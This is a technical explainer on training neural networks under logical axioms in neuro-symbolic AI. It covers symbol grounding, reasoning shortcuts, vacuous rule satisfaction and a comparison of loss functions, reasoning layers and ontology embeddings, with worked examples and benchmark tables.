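# Constraining the concepts of trained models with stated axioms

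## Axioms, learned concepts and grounding

A neural network learns to recognise a dog or a red light from examples, without anyone writing down how to do it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the answers in the training data. But people can easily state some rules about these concepts, such as that nothing is both a dog and a cat, that every dog is an animal, and that a car has to stop when the light is red. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to explicit logical reasoning, train networks under such rules. Related methods apply them to a network's internal vectors or to the text given to a language model.

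An *axiom* here is a stated rule, usually written in logic, that relates concepts to one another or to a model's outputs. Machine-learning papers more often use the terms "constraint" or "prior knowledge". Axioms are attractive because they are short, people can check them, and they leave the hard part, recognising things, to training. But a network can satisfy every axiom about dogs even if the internal variable it uses for "dog" tracks something else. Philosophers of language worked on a similar problem about words decades earlier.

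### Rules that state part of a meaning

Carnap (1952), in *Meaning postulates*, set two sentences side by side: "Fido is black or Fido is not black" and "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married". Both are true whatever the facts about Fido and Jack. The Fido sentence owes its truth to "or" and "not" alone. The Jack sentence also depends on what "bachelor" and "married" mean, so the ordinary rules for "or", "not" and "if" cannot certify it. Carnap's remedy was to add a rule to the artificial language he was describing. With B for bachelor and M for married, the rule is

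∀x (Bx → ¬Mx)

or in words: for every x, if x is B, then x is not M. He called this a *meaning postulate*. He gave no "rules of designation" for B and M, which would have fixed the property that each letter stands for, and for his purpose he needed none. The truth of the Jack sentence depends only on the fact that the two properties exclude each other, and the postulate supplies exactly that. One can picture it as a filter. Take every complete description of a possible situation, each of which settles who is B and who is M, and strike out the descriptions in which somebody is both. A sentence that holds in all the remaining descriptions is true by meaning. The same device works for relations: once "warmer than" has postulates making it transitive and barring anything from being warmer than itself, it follows that two things cannot each be warmer than the other.

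Carnap treated the choice of postulates as a decision rather than a discovery. Someone adds the postulate that all ravens are black if they want "raven" to apply only to black things, but not if a white raven would merely astonish them. He also distinguished his use of "postulate" from its more common use as a synonym for "axiom". Training doesn't require that distinction. "Nothing is both a dog and a cat" is arguably part of what the words mean and "cars stop at red lights" is traffic law, but both enter training as formulas to satisfy, so "axiom" can cover both.

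The bachelor postulate doesn't connect the symbol B to actual bachelors. A person who knew only that B and M exclude each other could not pick a bachelor out of a crowd, and the formula stays true if B stands for squares and M for circles. Adding more formulas narrows the possible interpretations, but often not to one.

### Grounding

*Grounding* is the link between a symbol or an internal concept and the thing in the world that it is supposed to stand for. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares the lack of this link to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, where looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings.

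*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) separates five uses of the word "grounding", two of which matter for axioms. *Relational grounding* connects a word to other words, as Carnap's postulates and lessons such as "bachelors are unmarried males" do. An axiom on its own supplies this kind of connection. *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the symbol grounding problem, and its modern version for networks that compute with vectors, concerns reference.

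*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) places the meaning of many words in experience with the world, including touch and muscle memory as well as sight. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that appealing to the senses leaves the question of meaning unanswered. A link from the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog is still a link between two representations inside one system, and someone has to explain what makes the image an image of dogs. Engineers mostly avoid the dispute by using a more modest standard and testing whether the internal variable takes the right value for each input.

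### What a concept can be inside a network

The view that a concept is a list of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions goes back to Aristotle, according to *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024). Wittgenstein's counterexample is "game". Football, Go and Tetris seem to share no defining property, only overlapping resemblances. On the rival view, a concept is a cluster in a space where similar things lie close together, and the cluster need not have a sharp edge. The concepts found in neural networks are much closer to this second view.

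A network turns each input into activations, the numerical values of its units. A concept can be a single named output. In a driving system, the designer might reserve one output for "red light" and read its value, between 0 and 1, as a probability. A concept can also be a direction in the space of activations, with inputs that have the property lying further along it than inputs that don't. Researchers look for such directions with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. Finally, a concept can be a region of that space, like Otsuka's clusters. In each case, someone has named a part of the network, and naming it does not change how the network behaves.

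So what should one ask of the named piece before granting that it is the concept? Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into tests that a program can run. They drew synthetic images in 18 classes, each a combination of a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy), and ran five image networks on them. They asked for the following:

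- The labels are grounded in the input: if roundness is what separates two classes, then changing only the roundness of the shapes changes the label.
- The concept is reusable: one procedure, here a linear probe, finds "horizontal" in every image that has it, including images from classes that the probe never saw in training.
- The concept is modular: deleting "horizontal" from the activations leaves "oval" and "fuzzy" in place.
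- The concept is causally used: deleting "horizontal" reduces the model to guessing on classes that involve it and changes nothing elsewhere.

The networks did well on every test except the causal one. That failure is hard to interpret, because the deletion method removed only information that a linear classifier can find, and the reported results come from removing a single direction. Lovering and Pavlick think the networks might do better on the causal test with better tools.

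Their grounding test checks only the labels, so a model could pass with well-grounded behaviour but badly grounded internal concepts. They acknowledge this limitation in a footnote.

### Hard-coding, labelling and constraining

A team that wants its model to have the concept "red light" can *hard-code* it by writing a test by hand, such as one that checks for a certain number of pixels of a certain hue in a round patch above the road. Early AI systems worked this way. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, took English commands about a virtual world of blocks, and its code tied the word "block" directly to objects in that world. SHRDLU also had axioms, including one that barred two blocks from occupying the same place, which the program used to discard impossible readings of a sentence. But the axioms didn't have to give "block" its meaning, because the code already did.

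Real images contain no such ready-made objects. In *Computational Approaches to Concepts Representation*, Fumagalli, Baratella and colleagues describe the classical approach as treating concepts as explicit formulas in a logical language, independent of how anyone might acquire them. The main surviving example is the *ontology*, a list of axioms, such as "every dog is an animal", about classes and relations. Medical ontologies of this kind are large and useful. Otsuka recounts that getting the knowledge out of human experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI. Even a complete ontology only relates terms to other terms, and contains no test that takes in a photograph and returns "dog".

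The team can instead *label* the concept. Annotators go through thousands of dashcam images and mark which ones contain a red light, and the network learns to reproduce the marks. Examples that include the correct concept values as well as the final answer provide *concept supervision*, and models that route their predictions through concepts trained this way are called concept bottleneck models. Labelling ties the concept directly to the world, example by example, but it is expensive and requires the team to choose its concepts in advance.

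The team can instead *constrain* the concept. It writes a rule that connects "red light" to the action the car should take, supplies images with the correct action, and trains the network to find concept values that satisfy the rule. Nobody has to label the red lights, which is why much of the interest in neuro-symbolic methods exists. How far the rule determines the concept depends on the rule itself and on what else the training data contain. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. A network sees three images of handwritten digits, and its only supervision is an axiom that the digits it predicts for the first two images must add up to the digit it predicts for the third. The network can satisfy this axiom perfectly by predicting 0 for every image, since 0 + 0 = 0.

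### Where an axiom can act

A rule can enter a model at four places.

- At the outputs. Training can penalise a classifier that gives high probability to both "dog" and "cat", or a final layer can make the combination impossible. Marra and colleagues stress the difference: a penalty encourages compliance and permits trade-offs, while an explicit check at the time of use can enforce it.
- At a named concept layer. One part of the model, the *concept extractor*, maps the image to values for "pedestrian", "red light" and so on. A fixed *reasoning layer* then derives the answer from those values by the stated rules.
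- In the hidden vectors. "Every dog is an animal" becomes a statement of geometry, for instance that the region for dogs lies inside the region for animals.
- In the training text. A language model reads sentences that state the rule or follow from it. Text of this sort plainly supplies relations between words. Whether it can supply reference is in dispute; Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can get there, above all after further training on human feedback.

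When a rule constrains outputs that already have labels, the labels ground the outputs' meanings and the rule only makes the outputs more consistent. Grounding is less secure in the named concept layer, where the rule often has to constrain variables that have no labels.

### The pedestrian and the red light

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a simplified driving task. The input is a dashcam image and the label is "stop" or "go". The concept extractor has an output for "pedestrian" and an output for "red light" (their version also has "green light", which plays no part in the rule). The axiom is

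stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

so the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training images come with the correct action and with no concept labels.

The "exactly when" matters because a one-way rule can be satisfied vacuously. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the example with a one-way rule: if there is a pedestrian or a red light, then stop. A model whose two concept outputs are always false satisfies this rule whatever the car does, because the "if" part never applies. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*. Under the two-way rule, the same outputs always entail "go", which contradicts the training examples labelled "stop".

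A model can obey the two-way rule but have the concepts swapped, so that its "red light" output fires for pedestrians and its "pedestrian" output for red lights.

| In the scene | Outputs that fire, correct model | Outputs that fire, swapped model | Action of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | go |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
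| both | both | both | stop |

These four rows cover every case, and the swapped model drives correctly in all of them, so more training images will not expose it, even if they include every combination. Using probabilities instead of true-or-false values does not help either. If the extractor treats the two concepts as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), where p and r are the values of the "pedestrian" and "red light" outputs. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and swapping the two values gives the same result. The training loss is therefore the same for both models.

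The cause is a symmetry. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", so a model can swap the two concepts and still satisfy the axiom. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a small addition problem in which a model can likewise exchange the digits 1 and 2 and still meet every constraint. The car can also drive perfectly if its "red light" output fires for both pedestrians and red lights and its "pedestrian" output never fires. Marconato and colleagues use the term *reasoning shortcut* for any such solution, in which the labels are right and the rules hold but the concepts have the wrong grounding.

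The example separates satisfaction from grounding. *Satisfaction* means that the model's concept values and its label together make the axiom true, which one can check from the model's outputs alone. *Grounding*, in the engineers' sense, means that the concept values match what is on the road. Marconato and colleagues (2023) require that for every image x the model's distribution over concepts equal the true one, p(C | x) = p\*(G | x), where C stands for the learned concepts and G for the real pedestrians and red lights. The swapped model has perfect satisfaction but fails this condition on every scene that contains a pedestrian without a red light or a red light without a pedestrian. The condition assumes that there is a fact about which concept values are correct, which is easy to accept for red lights but harder for vaguer concepts.

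The swap does no harm in a car that only has to stop and go under this one rule, as Marconato and colleagues say. It becomes a problem once somebody relies on the concepts themselves. An engineer who asks why the car stopped for a child will read "red light" in the log. The danger is greater if the team moves the trained extractor into an ambulance, with a new rule that the vehicle may proceed in an emergency as long as there is no pedestrian. If a person then steps into the road during an emergency, the ambulance drives on because the extractor outputs "red light" instead of "pedestrian".

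## Loss terms and reasoning layers that carry axioms into training

Training a network involves computing a *loss*, a number that is high when the outputs are bad, and its *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An axiom such as stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light) is either true or false of a set of concept values, so it provides no useful gradient. Training under the axiom therefore requires turning it into a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's outputs, or finding another way to train without that gradient.

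An early method built the network out of the rules instead of adding a loss term or a reasoning layer. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) traces this idea to KBANN, which Shavlik and Towell published in 1989. Known facts became input units, intermediate conclusions became hidden units and final conclusions became output units. The system then added some spare units, perturbed the weights slightly and trained the network on examples. This comes close to hard-coding, because whoever writes the rules has to define each concept in terms of the input features, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Training also often corrupted the initial rules. Later methods leave recognition to an ordinary network and apply the rules to its outputs.

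### Degrees of truth

*Fuzzy logic* lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) builds a complete logical language on this idea. Each object is an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Each predicate, such as "is a red light", is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the array and returns a degree of truth. "For all x" becomes a kind of average over the examples. Training then adjusts the networks to make the axioms as true as possible. Badreddine and colleagues call any assignment of arrays and functions to the symbols a "grounding". Even a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights has a grounding in this sense, so their term is weaker than the one used here.

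The connectives need replacements too, and there are several to choose from. Suppose the concept extractor outputs 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light", and the correct action is "stop". The truth of the driving rule is then just the truth of "pedestrian or red light". Three common versions of "or" give three answers:

- The product version computes a + b − ab, which is 0.92.
- The Gödel version takes the larger value, which is 0.9.
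- The Łukasiewicz version adds the values and caps the sum at 1. Here the sum is 1.1, so the answer is 1.

All three agree with ordinary "or" when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but they train a network differently. The product version corrects both concept outputs, though the correction for "red light" is eight times as large. The Gödel version corrects only the larger output. The Łukasiewicz version corrects neither, because it already counts the rule as fully true. It would do the same at 0.5 and 0.5, when the network is at even odds on both concepts. Marconato and colleagues mention this kind of defect, noting that for some problems the values that maximise a fuzzy score correspond to no true-or-false solution of the rule. They add that logically equivalent formulas can get different scores. For example, "red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but when "red light" has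 a value of 0.9, the product version scores the longer formula 0.99.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, compared these operators on a standard task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The product version recognized digits best, at 91.7%, compared with 87.5% for Łukasiewicz and 82.9% for Gödel. They attribute the Gödel result to that version's sparse corrections.

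A trained Logic Tensor Network first picks the most probable concept values, then the label that best satisfies the rule given those values. According to Marconato and colleagues, the output can still break the rule. The method needs little computation because it doesn't consider every combination of concept values, but it tends to get stuck in poor solutions more easily than the probabilistic methods. It comes close to hard-coding only if the designer writes a predicate's function by hand, which the language allows.

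### The semantic loss

The *semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps ordinary true-or-false logic and puts the smoothness into probabilities. With "pedestrian" at 0.2 and "red light" at 0.9, and the two treated as independent, the four possible situations have these probabilities:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
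| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

If the label is "stop", the last three rows obey the rule and their probabilities add up to 0.92. The semantic loss is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, so it is −ln 0.92 = 0.083. Had the label been "go", only the first row would obey the rule and the loss would be −ln 0.08 = 2.53. In general, for an input x with label y and a rule K,

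semantic loss = −ln Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept values c that make K true together with y.

Swapping the two concept values still gives a loss of 0.083, and the gradient doesn't reveal the swap either. It raises "red light" about eight times as strongly as "pedestrian" because "red light" already has the higher value. If a network outputs 0.9 for "pedestrian" when the input shows a red light, the gradient raises "pedestrian" more strongly instead, which reinforces the mistake.

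The semantic loss is a penalty that the designer adds to the ordinary loss on the labels, multiplied by a weight the designer has to choose. The network has to learn the label as well as the concepts, which makes this method very different from hard-coding the rule. The penalty pushes the two outputs to agree under the rule. After training, the designer can discard the rule to save memory, but then nothing enforces it. Marconato and colleagues point out that even a network with a semantic loss of exactly zero on the training data may break the rule on new inputs.

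The sum is the slow part to compute, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept and passes a billion at thirty. No known method computes such sums exactly and quickly in every case. The usual remedy is *knowledge compilation*, which rewrites the rule once, before training, as a network of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. This often, but not always, makes the sum manageable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, found both the semantic loss and DeepProbLog, which uses the same technique, intractable on three of their four tasks.

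### A probabilistic reasoning layer

*DeepProbLog*, from 2018, computes the same sum but keeps the rule in the model after training. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language whose facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. The programmer writes the rule as a program, which takes one line for adding two digits: the answer is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z is X + Y. The network outputs a probability for each digit, and the program adds up the probabilities of the digit pairs that give each answer. Because every step is addition or multiplication, the gradient passes back through the program into the network.

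In the driving example, the layer outputs "stop" with probability 0.92, and training minimises −ln 0.92, which equals the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues report that the two methods have the same effect on the concept extractor if training reaches the optimum. At test time they differ, because the reasoning layer gives zero probability to any label that contradicts the concept values, so it cannot output "go" when the extractor reports a red light. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to action. If the extractor misses the red light, the layer will output "go" without breaking the rule.

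DeepProbLog therefore hard-codes the whole path from concepts to label and learns only the concepts in training. It is also slow. Takemura and Inoue timed several methods on a variant of digit addition in which the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by a number k. With 25,600 training examples, a plain network took about 16 seconds, Logic Tensor Networks about 44, the semantic loss between 124 and 363 depending on k, and DeepProbLog between 3,132 and 4,100. DeepProbLog was somewhat more accurate, however. With k = 9, it recognised 89.5% of the digits, against 88.0% for the semantic loss and 82.5% for Logic Tensor Networks.

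### Abductive learning

*Abductive learning*, which Zhi-Hua Zhou described in 2019, does not need a smooth rule. Abduction is reasoning backwards from a result to something that would explain it. For each training example, the method takes the network's most probable concept values and checks whether they yield the correct label under the rule. If they do not, it searches for the nearest concept values that do. It then trains the network on those values as if a person had supplied them.

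Suppose the extractor outputs 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "red light" on an image labelled "stop". The most probable reading is that neither is present, which implies "go". Changing either concept to "yes" makes the reading imply "stop", and both changes are equally close if distance means the number of concepts changed. If distance takes the probabilities into account, changing "red light" is closer, since 0.4 is nearer to 1 than 0.2 is. If the image actually shows a pedestrian and no red light, the network then trains on a false concept label, with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one.

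With the original values of 0.2 and 0.9, no repair is needed. The most probable reading, a red light and no pedestrian, already implies "stop", so it becomes the training target. Its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which gives a loss of 0.33. The next table compares how each method corrects the same two outputs. Training moves an output against the slope of the loss, so a negative slope means the output goes up.

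| Method | Loss | Slope for "pedestrian" (0.2) | Slope for "red light" (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, product | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Fuzzy, Gödel | 0.10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fuzzy, Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic loss or DeepProbLog | 0.083 | −0.11 | −0.87 |
| Abductive learning | 0.33 | +1.25 | −1.11 |

Abductive learning is the only method here that lowers the "pedestrian" output, because it picks one explanation and trains towards it, while the others allow for both being present. This helps when the guess is right but makes a wrong guess harder to undo, which is consistent with the finding that abductive learning, like Logic Tensor Networks, is prone to poor solutions.

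As in DeepProbLog, the step from concepts to label is hard-coded. At test time the method applies the rule to the predicted concepts to derive the label, so its outputs obey the rule. The rule can be any program that a solver can search, and the method doesn't need to sum over all combinations, though the search can be long. When several repairs would work, the designer's choice of distance determines which concept gets the credit.

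### Output layers that cannot break a rule

Some rules relate a network's final outputs to one another, and a very simple layer can prevent violations of these rules. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, start with subclass rules, such as the rule that an X-ray image showing the stomach also shows the gastrointestinal system. Their layer keeps the value for "stomach" and sets the value for "gastrointestinal system" to the larger of the two. The broader class then always scores at least as high as the narrower one, whatever the network's weights, so the rule holds at any threshold the user picks. Applied to the one-way rule that a pedestrian or a red light implies "stop", the same layer would set "stop" to the largest of the three values. If the network gave "stop" a value of 0.4 and the larger of the other two values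 were 0.9, the layer would raise "stop" to 0.9.

Attaching this layer to a network and training with the usual loss can make the network worse. For example, an image might show part of the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and the network might output 0.3 for "stomach" and 0.1 for "gastrointestinal system". The layer raises the second value to 0.3. The usual loss is then −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln 0.3, where both terms depend on the "stomach" output. The slope of the loss with respect to that output is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9, so training raises the "stomach" output even though the image shows no stomach, and the network's own output for "gastrointestinal system" gets no correction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that the narrower class's output can count toward the broader class only when the narrower class is present. The slopes become +1.4 for "stomach" and −10 for "gastrointestinal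 system", so training correctly lowers the first output and raises the second.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extend the layer to rules with several conditions, including negative ones. For example, if an image shows the abdomen but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, then it shows the lower abdomen. The layer computes the smallest set of classes that contains the network's predictions and obeys every rule, in time proportional to the number of rules. This works as long as no class depends, through some chain of rules, on its own absence. Without that restriction there may be no smallest set, or several, and finding one can take exponential time. They report better results than earlier systems on 20 benchmarks with subclass rules and 16 with the more general rules.

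The conclusion of a rule in this form is always that some class is present. "Nothing is both a dog and a cat" doesn't fit directly, because its conclusion is that one of the classes is absent. The layer hard-codes how the classes relate, but the model must still learn to recognise each class, usually from labels for the classes themselves.

Of these techniques, only KBANN is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026 Marconato and colleagues analysed probabilistic layers, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning as the four main designs, and cited faster approximations of the probabilistic layer from 2025 and 2026. For output layers that guarantee the axioms are satisfied, they cited CCN+, a 2024 system. Takemura and Inoue used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks as baselines in July 2026. These are all examples of use in research rather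 than in products.

### How training comes to satisfy a rule vacuously

A model satisfies "if P then Q" vacuously when it never asserts P. Gradients explain why training so often ends up there. Write p and q for the network's probabilities of P and Q. The product version of the rule, which is also the probability that the rule holds if P and Q are independent, is

1 − p + pq

At p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, this is 0.76. Its slope in p is −1 + q = −0.8, and its slope in q is p = 0.3, so making the rule truer mostly means lowering p. The semantic loss takes the logarithm, which scales both slopes equally.

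The imbalance also gets worse as training goes on, because the push on Q is proportional to p. If p and q could move freely in steps of 0.1 times the slope, then after four steps P would be at 0 and Q would have stopped at about 0.27. The rule would be perfectly true, but the network would have learned almost nothing about Q. Training raises Q more than it lowers P only when p + q is above 1. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, for example, the pushes on P and Q are −0.7 and +0.9. A one-way rule can therefore teach a network about Q only if something else keeps P up.

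Li and colleagues built an experiment around this using MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training set and instead supplied the rule that any image classified as a 9 when turned upside down is a 6. A network can use this rule as intended and learn to recognise 6s without seeing a labelled one, but it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9. Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment in 2026 with more methods, including NeurASP, which resembles DeepProbLog but uses a different style of logic programming, and DeepStochLog, which expresses the rules as a probabilistic grammar. The last two columns for each run cover only the test images of 6s, and all figures are percentages.

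| Method | 2024: all digits correct | 2024: upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 2024: 6 classified as 6 | 2026: all digits correct | 2026: upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 2026: 6 classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
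| Logic Tensor Networks | – | – | – | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| NeurASP | – | – | – | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | – | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Li's distributional loss | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | – | – | – | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

The plain network already classified most upside-down 6s as 9s, an ability a network needs to learn anything from the rule. Training with the semantic loss almost eliminated that ability. Rule satisfaction rose from 27.4% to 97.0%, but the network still recognised no 6s and its overall accuracy fell, so the satisfaction figure alone would have made the training look successful.

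### A loss that keeps track of how the rule holds

Li and colleagues propose a fix that first rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". Each half gets a loss, which is 0 when that half holds and grows the further it is from holding. The loss for the whole rule is a weighted average of the two, with weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts these weights along with the network, so that they come to show which half makes the rule true for a given input.

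When a rule joins two conditions with "or", giving weight to both for a while can keep training from getting stuck. Li and colleagues give the example of a number v that must satisfy "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2", where the first condition is impossible. Suppose the rule's loss is the smaller of the two conditions' losses and v starts at 0. The impossible condition has the smaller loss, 1 against 2, and its slope there is zero, so v never moves. If the two losses are weighted equally instead, the slope is −1.5 and v rises towards 2/3, where the second condition becomes true.

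The other part of the method is the *distributional loss*, which sets the rule's weight automatically. Penalty methods need a hand-picked weight, and a bad choice lets either the rule or the labels dominate training. Li and colleagues treat the network's violation score for the rule as a random quantity whose target is exactly 0. They model it as a bell curve, cut off below 0, with its centre at the current score and an adjustable width. The loss measures how far this curve is from the target, in the same units as the ordinary loss on the labels. Training keeps re-estimating the width from the average score. As the network comes to obey the rule, the width shrinks and the remaining violations count for more.

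In their own test the method recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and its overall accuracy of 98.8% was comparable to training with all the labels. On images from USPS, a different digit collection, it still recognised 75.2% of the 6s. The other three tasks tested the same loss on different rules:

- In handwritten formulas, where no two operators may stand side by side, and with labels for only 2% of the training set, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.1% and rule satisfaction from 64.0% to 82.4%.
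- For shortest distances in a graph, which must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, the mean squared error fell from 8.90 to 7.09 and satisfaction rose from 43.9% to 69.0%. An older penalty method, DL2, raised satisfaction almost as much, to 65.3%, but pushed the error up to 14.21.
- On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader groups, the rule required the probability of each group to be 0 or 1. Accuracy rose by between 2.4 and 15.2 percentage points, depending on the network.

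The method added less than 8% to the computation per pass through the data on CIFAR-100. But because it is a penalty, it doesn't guarantee that the axioms hold at test time, and the satisfaction rate was only 69.0%.

It is less clear why the loss leads to Q rather than to "not P". Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have settled, the loss for an "or" equals the smaller of the losses for its two halves, so the formula itself does not favour recognising 6s. The labelled 9s probably do. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a network trained to recognise real 9s tends to classify upside-down 6s as 9s too, which keeps P high. If so, the result depends on how the training runs, as the 2026 repetition suggests. Takemura and Inoue got 0.0% on the 6s with the same method, but they trained for 5 passes over 10,000 examples, while the original experiment used 60 passes. Their result is therefore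 weak evidence that the method fails and better evidence that it is slow or sensitive to its settings.

### Rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue represent the rules as a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row is a rule, each column is a statement or its negation, and a 1 means that the rule has that column as a condition. A constraint becomes a rule for deriving a dummy statement z, meaning "violation". For example, one rule derives z if the upside-down image is a 9 and the image itself is not a 6. Matrix multiplication then gives the degree to which the network's outputs derive each statement, and the loss pushes the value of z towards 0.

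The multiplication amounts to a Łukasiewicz "and". For the rule about 6s and 9s, with z itself set to false, the degree of violation reduces to

max(0, p − q)

Unlike in the product version, lowering P and raising Q by the same amount reduce the violation equally whenever p is larger than q. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the two pushes are the same size, whereas the product version pushes P down with strength 0.8 and Q up with strength 0.3. With labelled 9s holding P up, an equal push could well be enough to teach Q.

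Takemura and Inoue instead explain their results by the matrix's structure. They argue that because each cell corresponds to one definite statement, the network is forced to produce values close to 0 or 1, whereas the softer methods can spread probability around. But the violation is already zero at p = q = 0.5, so the formula alone doesn't force values close to 0 or 1. Their own results also count against the explanation, as they partly acknowledge. NeurASP also works with definite statements and recognised no 6s, while DeepStochLog, a probabilistic method, recognised 97.7%. When they hid the 9s instead and reversed the rule, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of them and the matrix method only 65.6%. On USPS images the matrix method recognised 42.4% of the missing 6s and 19.4% of the missing 9s. It avoids vacuous satisfaction better than most of the methods compared, but it isn't the best of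 them on MNIST, and the test covers only one kind of rule on handwritten digits.

The same paper also tests digit addition with very few sums, where several wrong readings of the digits fit the labels. These readings are reasoning shortcuts rather than vacuous satisfaction. In the hardest version, training used only 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the matrix method classified 41.1% of the digits correctly. Also training on 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 raised this to 99.5%, and NeurASP improved from 41.1% to 99.3%.

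The printed rules for this test come very close to hard-coding. For the label 5, the NeurASP program allows the digit pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The matrix version includes only (2, 3), the pair actually in the images. A rule that images labelled 5 show a 2 and then a 3 is concept supervision written as logic. Only the correct reading of the digits satisfies all four printed rules, so the 41.1% is hard to explain if training used them in that form. Takemura and Inoue say that the printed rules illustrate the matrix encoding and that every method had the same constraint and label information.

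## Concepts trained as regions in a vector space

If each class is a region of a vector space and each individual is a point, constraining the regions can make an axiom hold for every input, whereas a penalty on a network's outputs can't guarantee that it will hold for new ones. "Every dog is an animal" means that the dog region lies inside the animal region, so every point in "dog" is also in "animal". "Nothing is both a dog and a cat" means that the dog and cat regions don't overlap.

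Researchers call the result an *ontology embedding*. Training starts with randomly placed regions, then moves and resizes them until they fit the axioms. The input is usually an ontology and a list of facts, such as "Fido is a dog", with no images. The position of Fido's point therefore depends on the axioms and the facts about Fido.

### Balls

Kulmanov, Liu-Wei and colleagues (2019), in *EL Embeddings*, represent each class as a ball with a centre and a radius. For an axiom of the form "every C is a D", the main part of the loss is

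max(0, distance between the centres + radius of C − radius of D)

The first two terms add up to the distance from D's centre to the farthest point of C. Suppose the "dog" ball has radius 0.5, the "animal" ball has radius 2 and their centres are 1 apart. The farthest point of "dog" is 1.5 from the centre of "animal", which is less than 2, so the loss is 0. If "animal" had radius 1, "dog" would stick out by 0.5, and the loss would be 0.5. Training can reduce the loss by moving the centres together, shrinking "dog" or enlarging "animal", and the loss doesn't favour any of the three.

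For "nothing is both a C and a D", the loss is max(0, radius of C + radius of D − distance between the centres). Two balls of radius 0.5 with centres 0.8 apart overlap by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. The full formulas also contain a *margin*, which can require one ball to lie at least a set distance inside another, and a term that pulls every centre to a distance of 1 from the origin.

A relation such as "has child" is represented as a vector. To satisfy "every parent has a child who is a person", the "parent" ball must lie inside the "person" ball after being shifted by that vector. But the shift takes each point to exactly one other point, so it cannot represent a parent with two children.

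### Overlaps and collapse

The overlap of two balls is not itself a ball (in two dimensions it is a lens), which complicates axioms with "and". Kulmanov and colleagues tested their method on a small family ontology that includes one such axiom: everyone who is female and a parent is a mother. The overlap of "female" and "parent" therefore has to fit inside "mother". They worked out the smallest ball containing the overlap, but the gradients of the resulting loss were too large to use. Their substitute loss requires the centre of "mother" to lie in both other balls and the radius of "mother" to be at least that of the smaller one.

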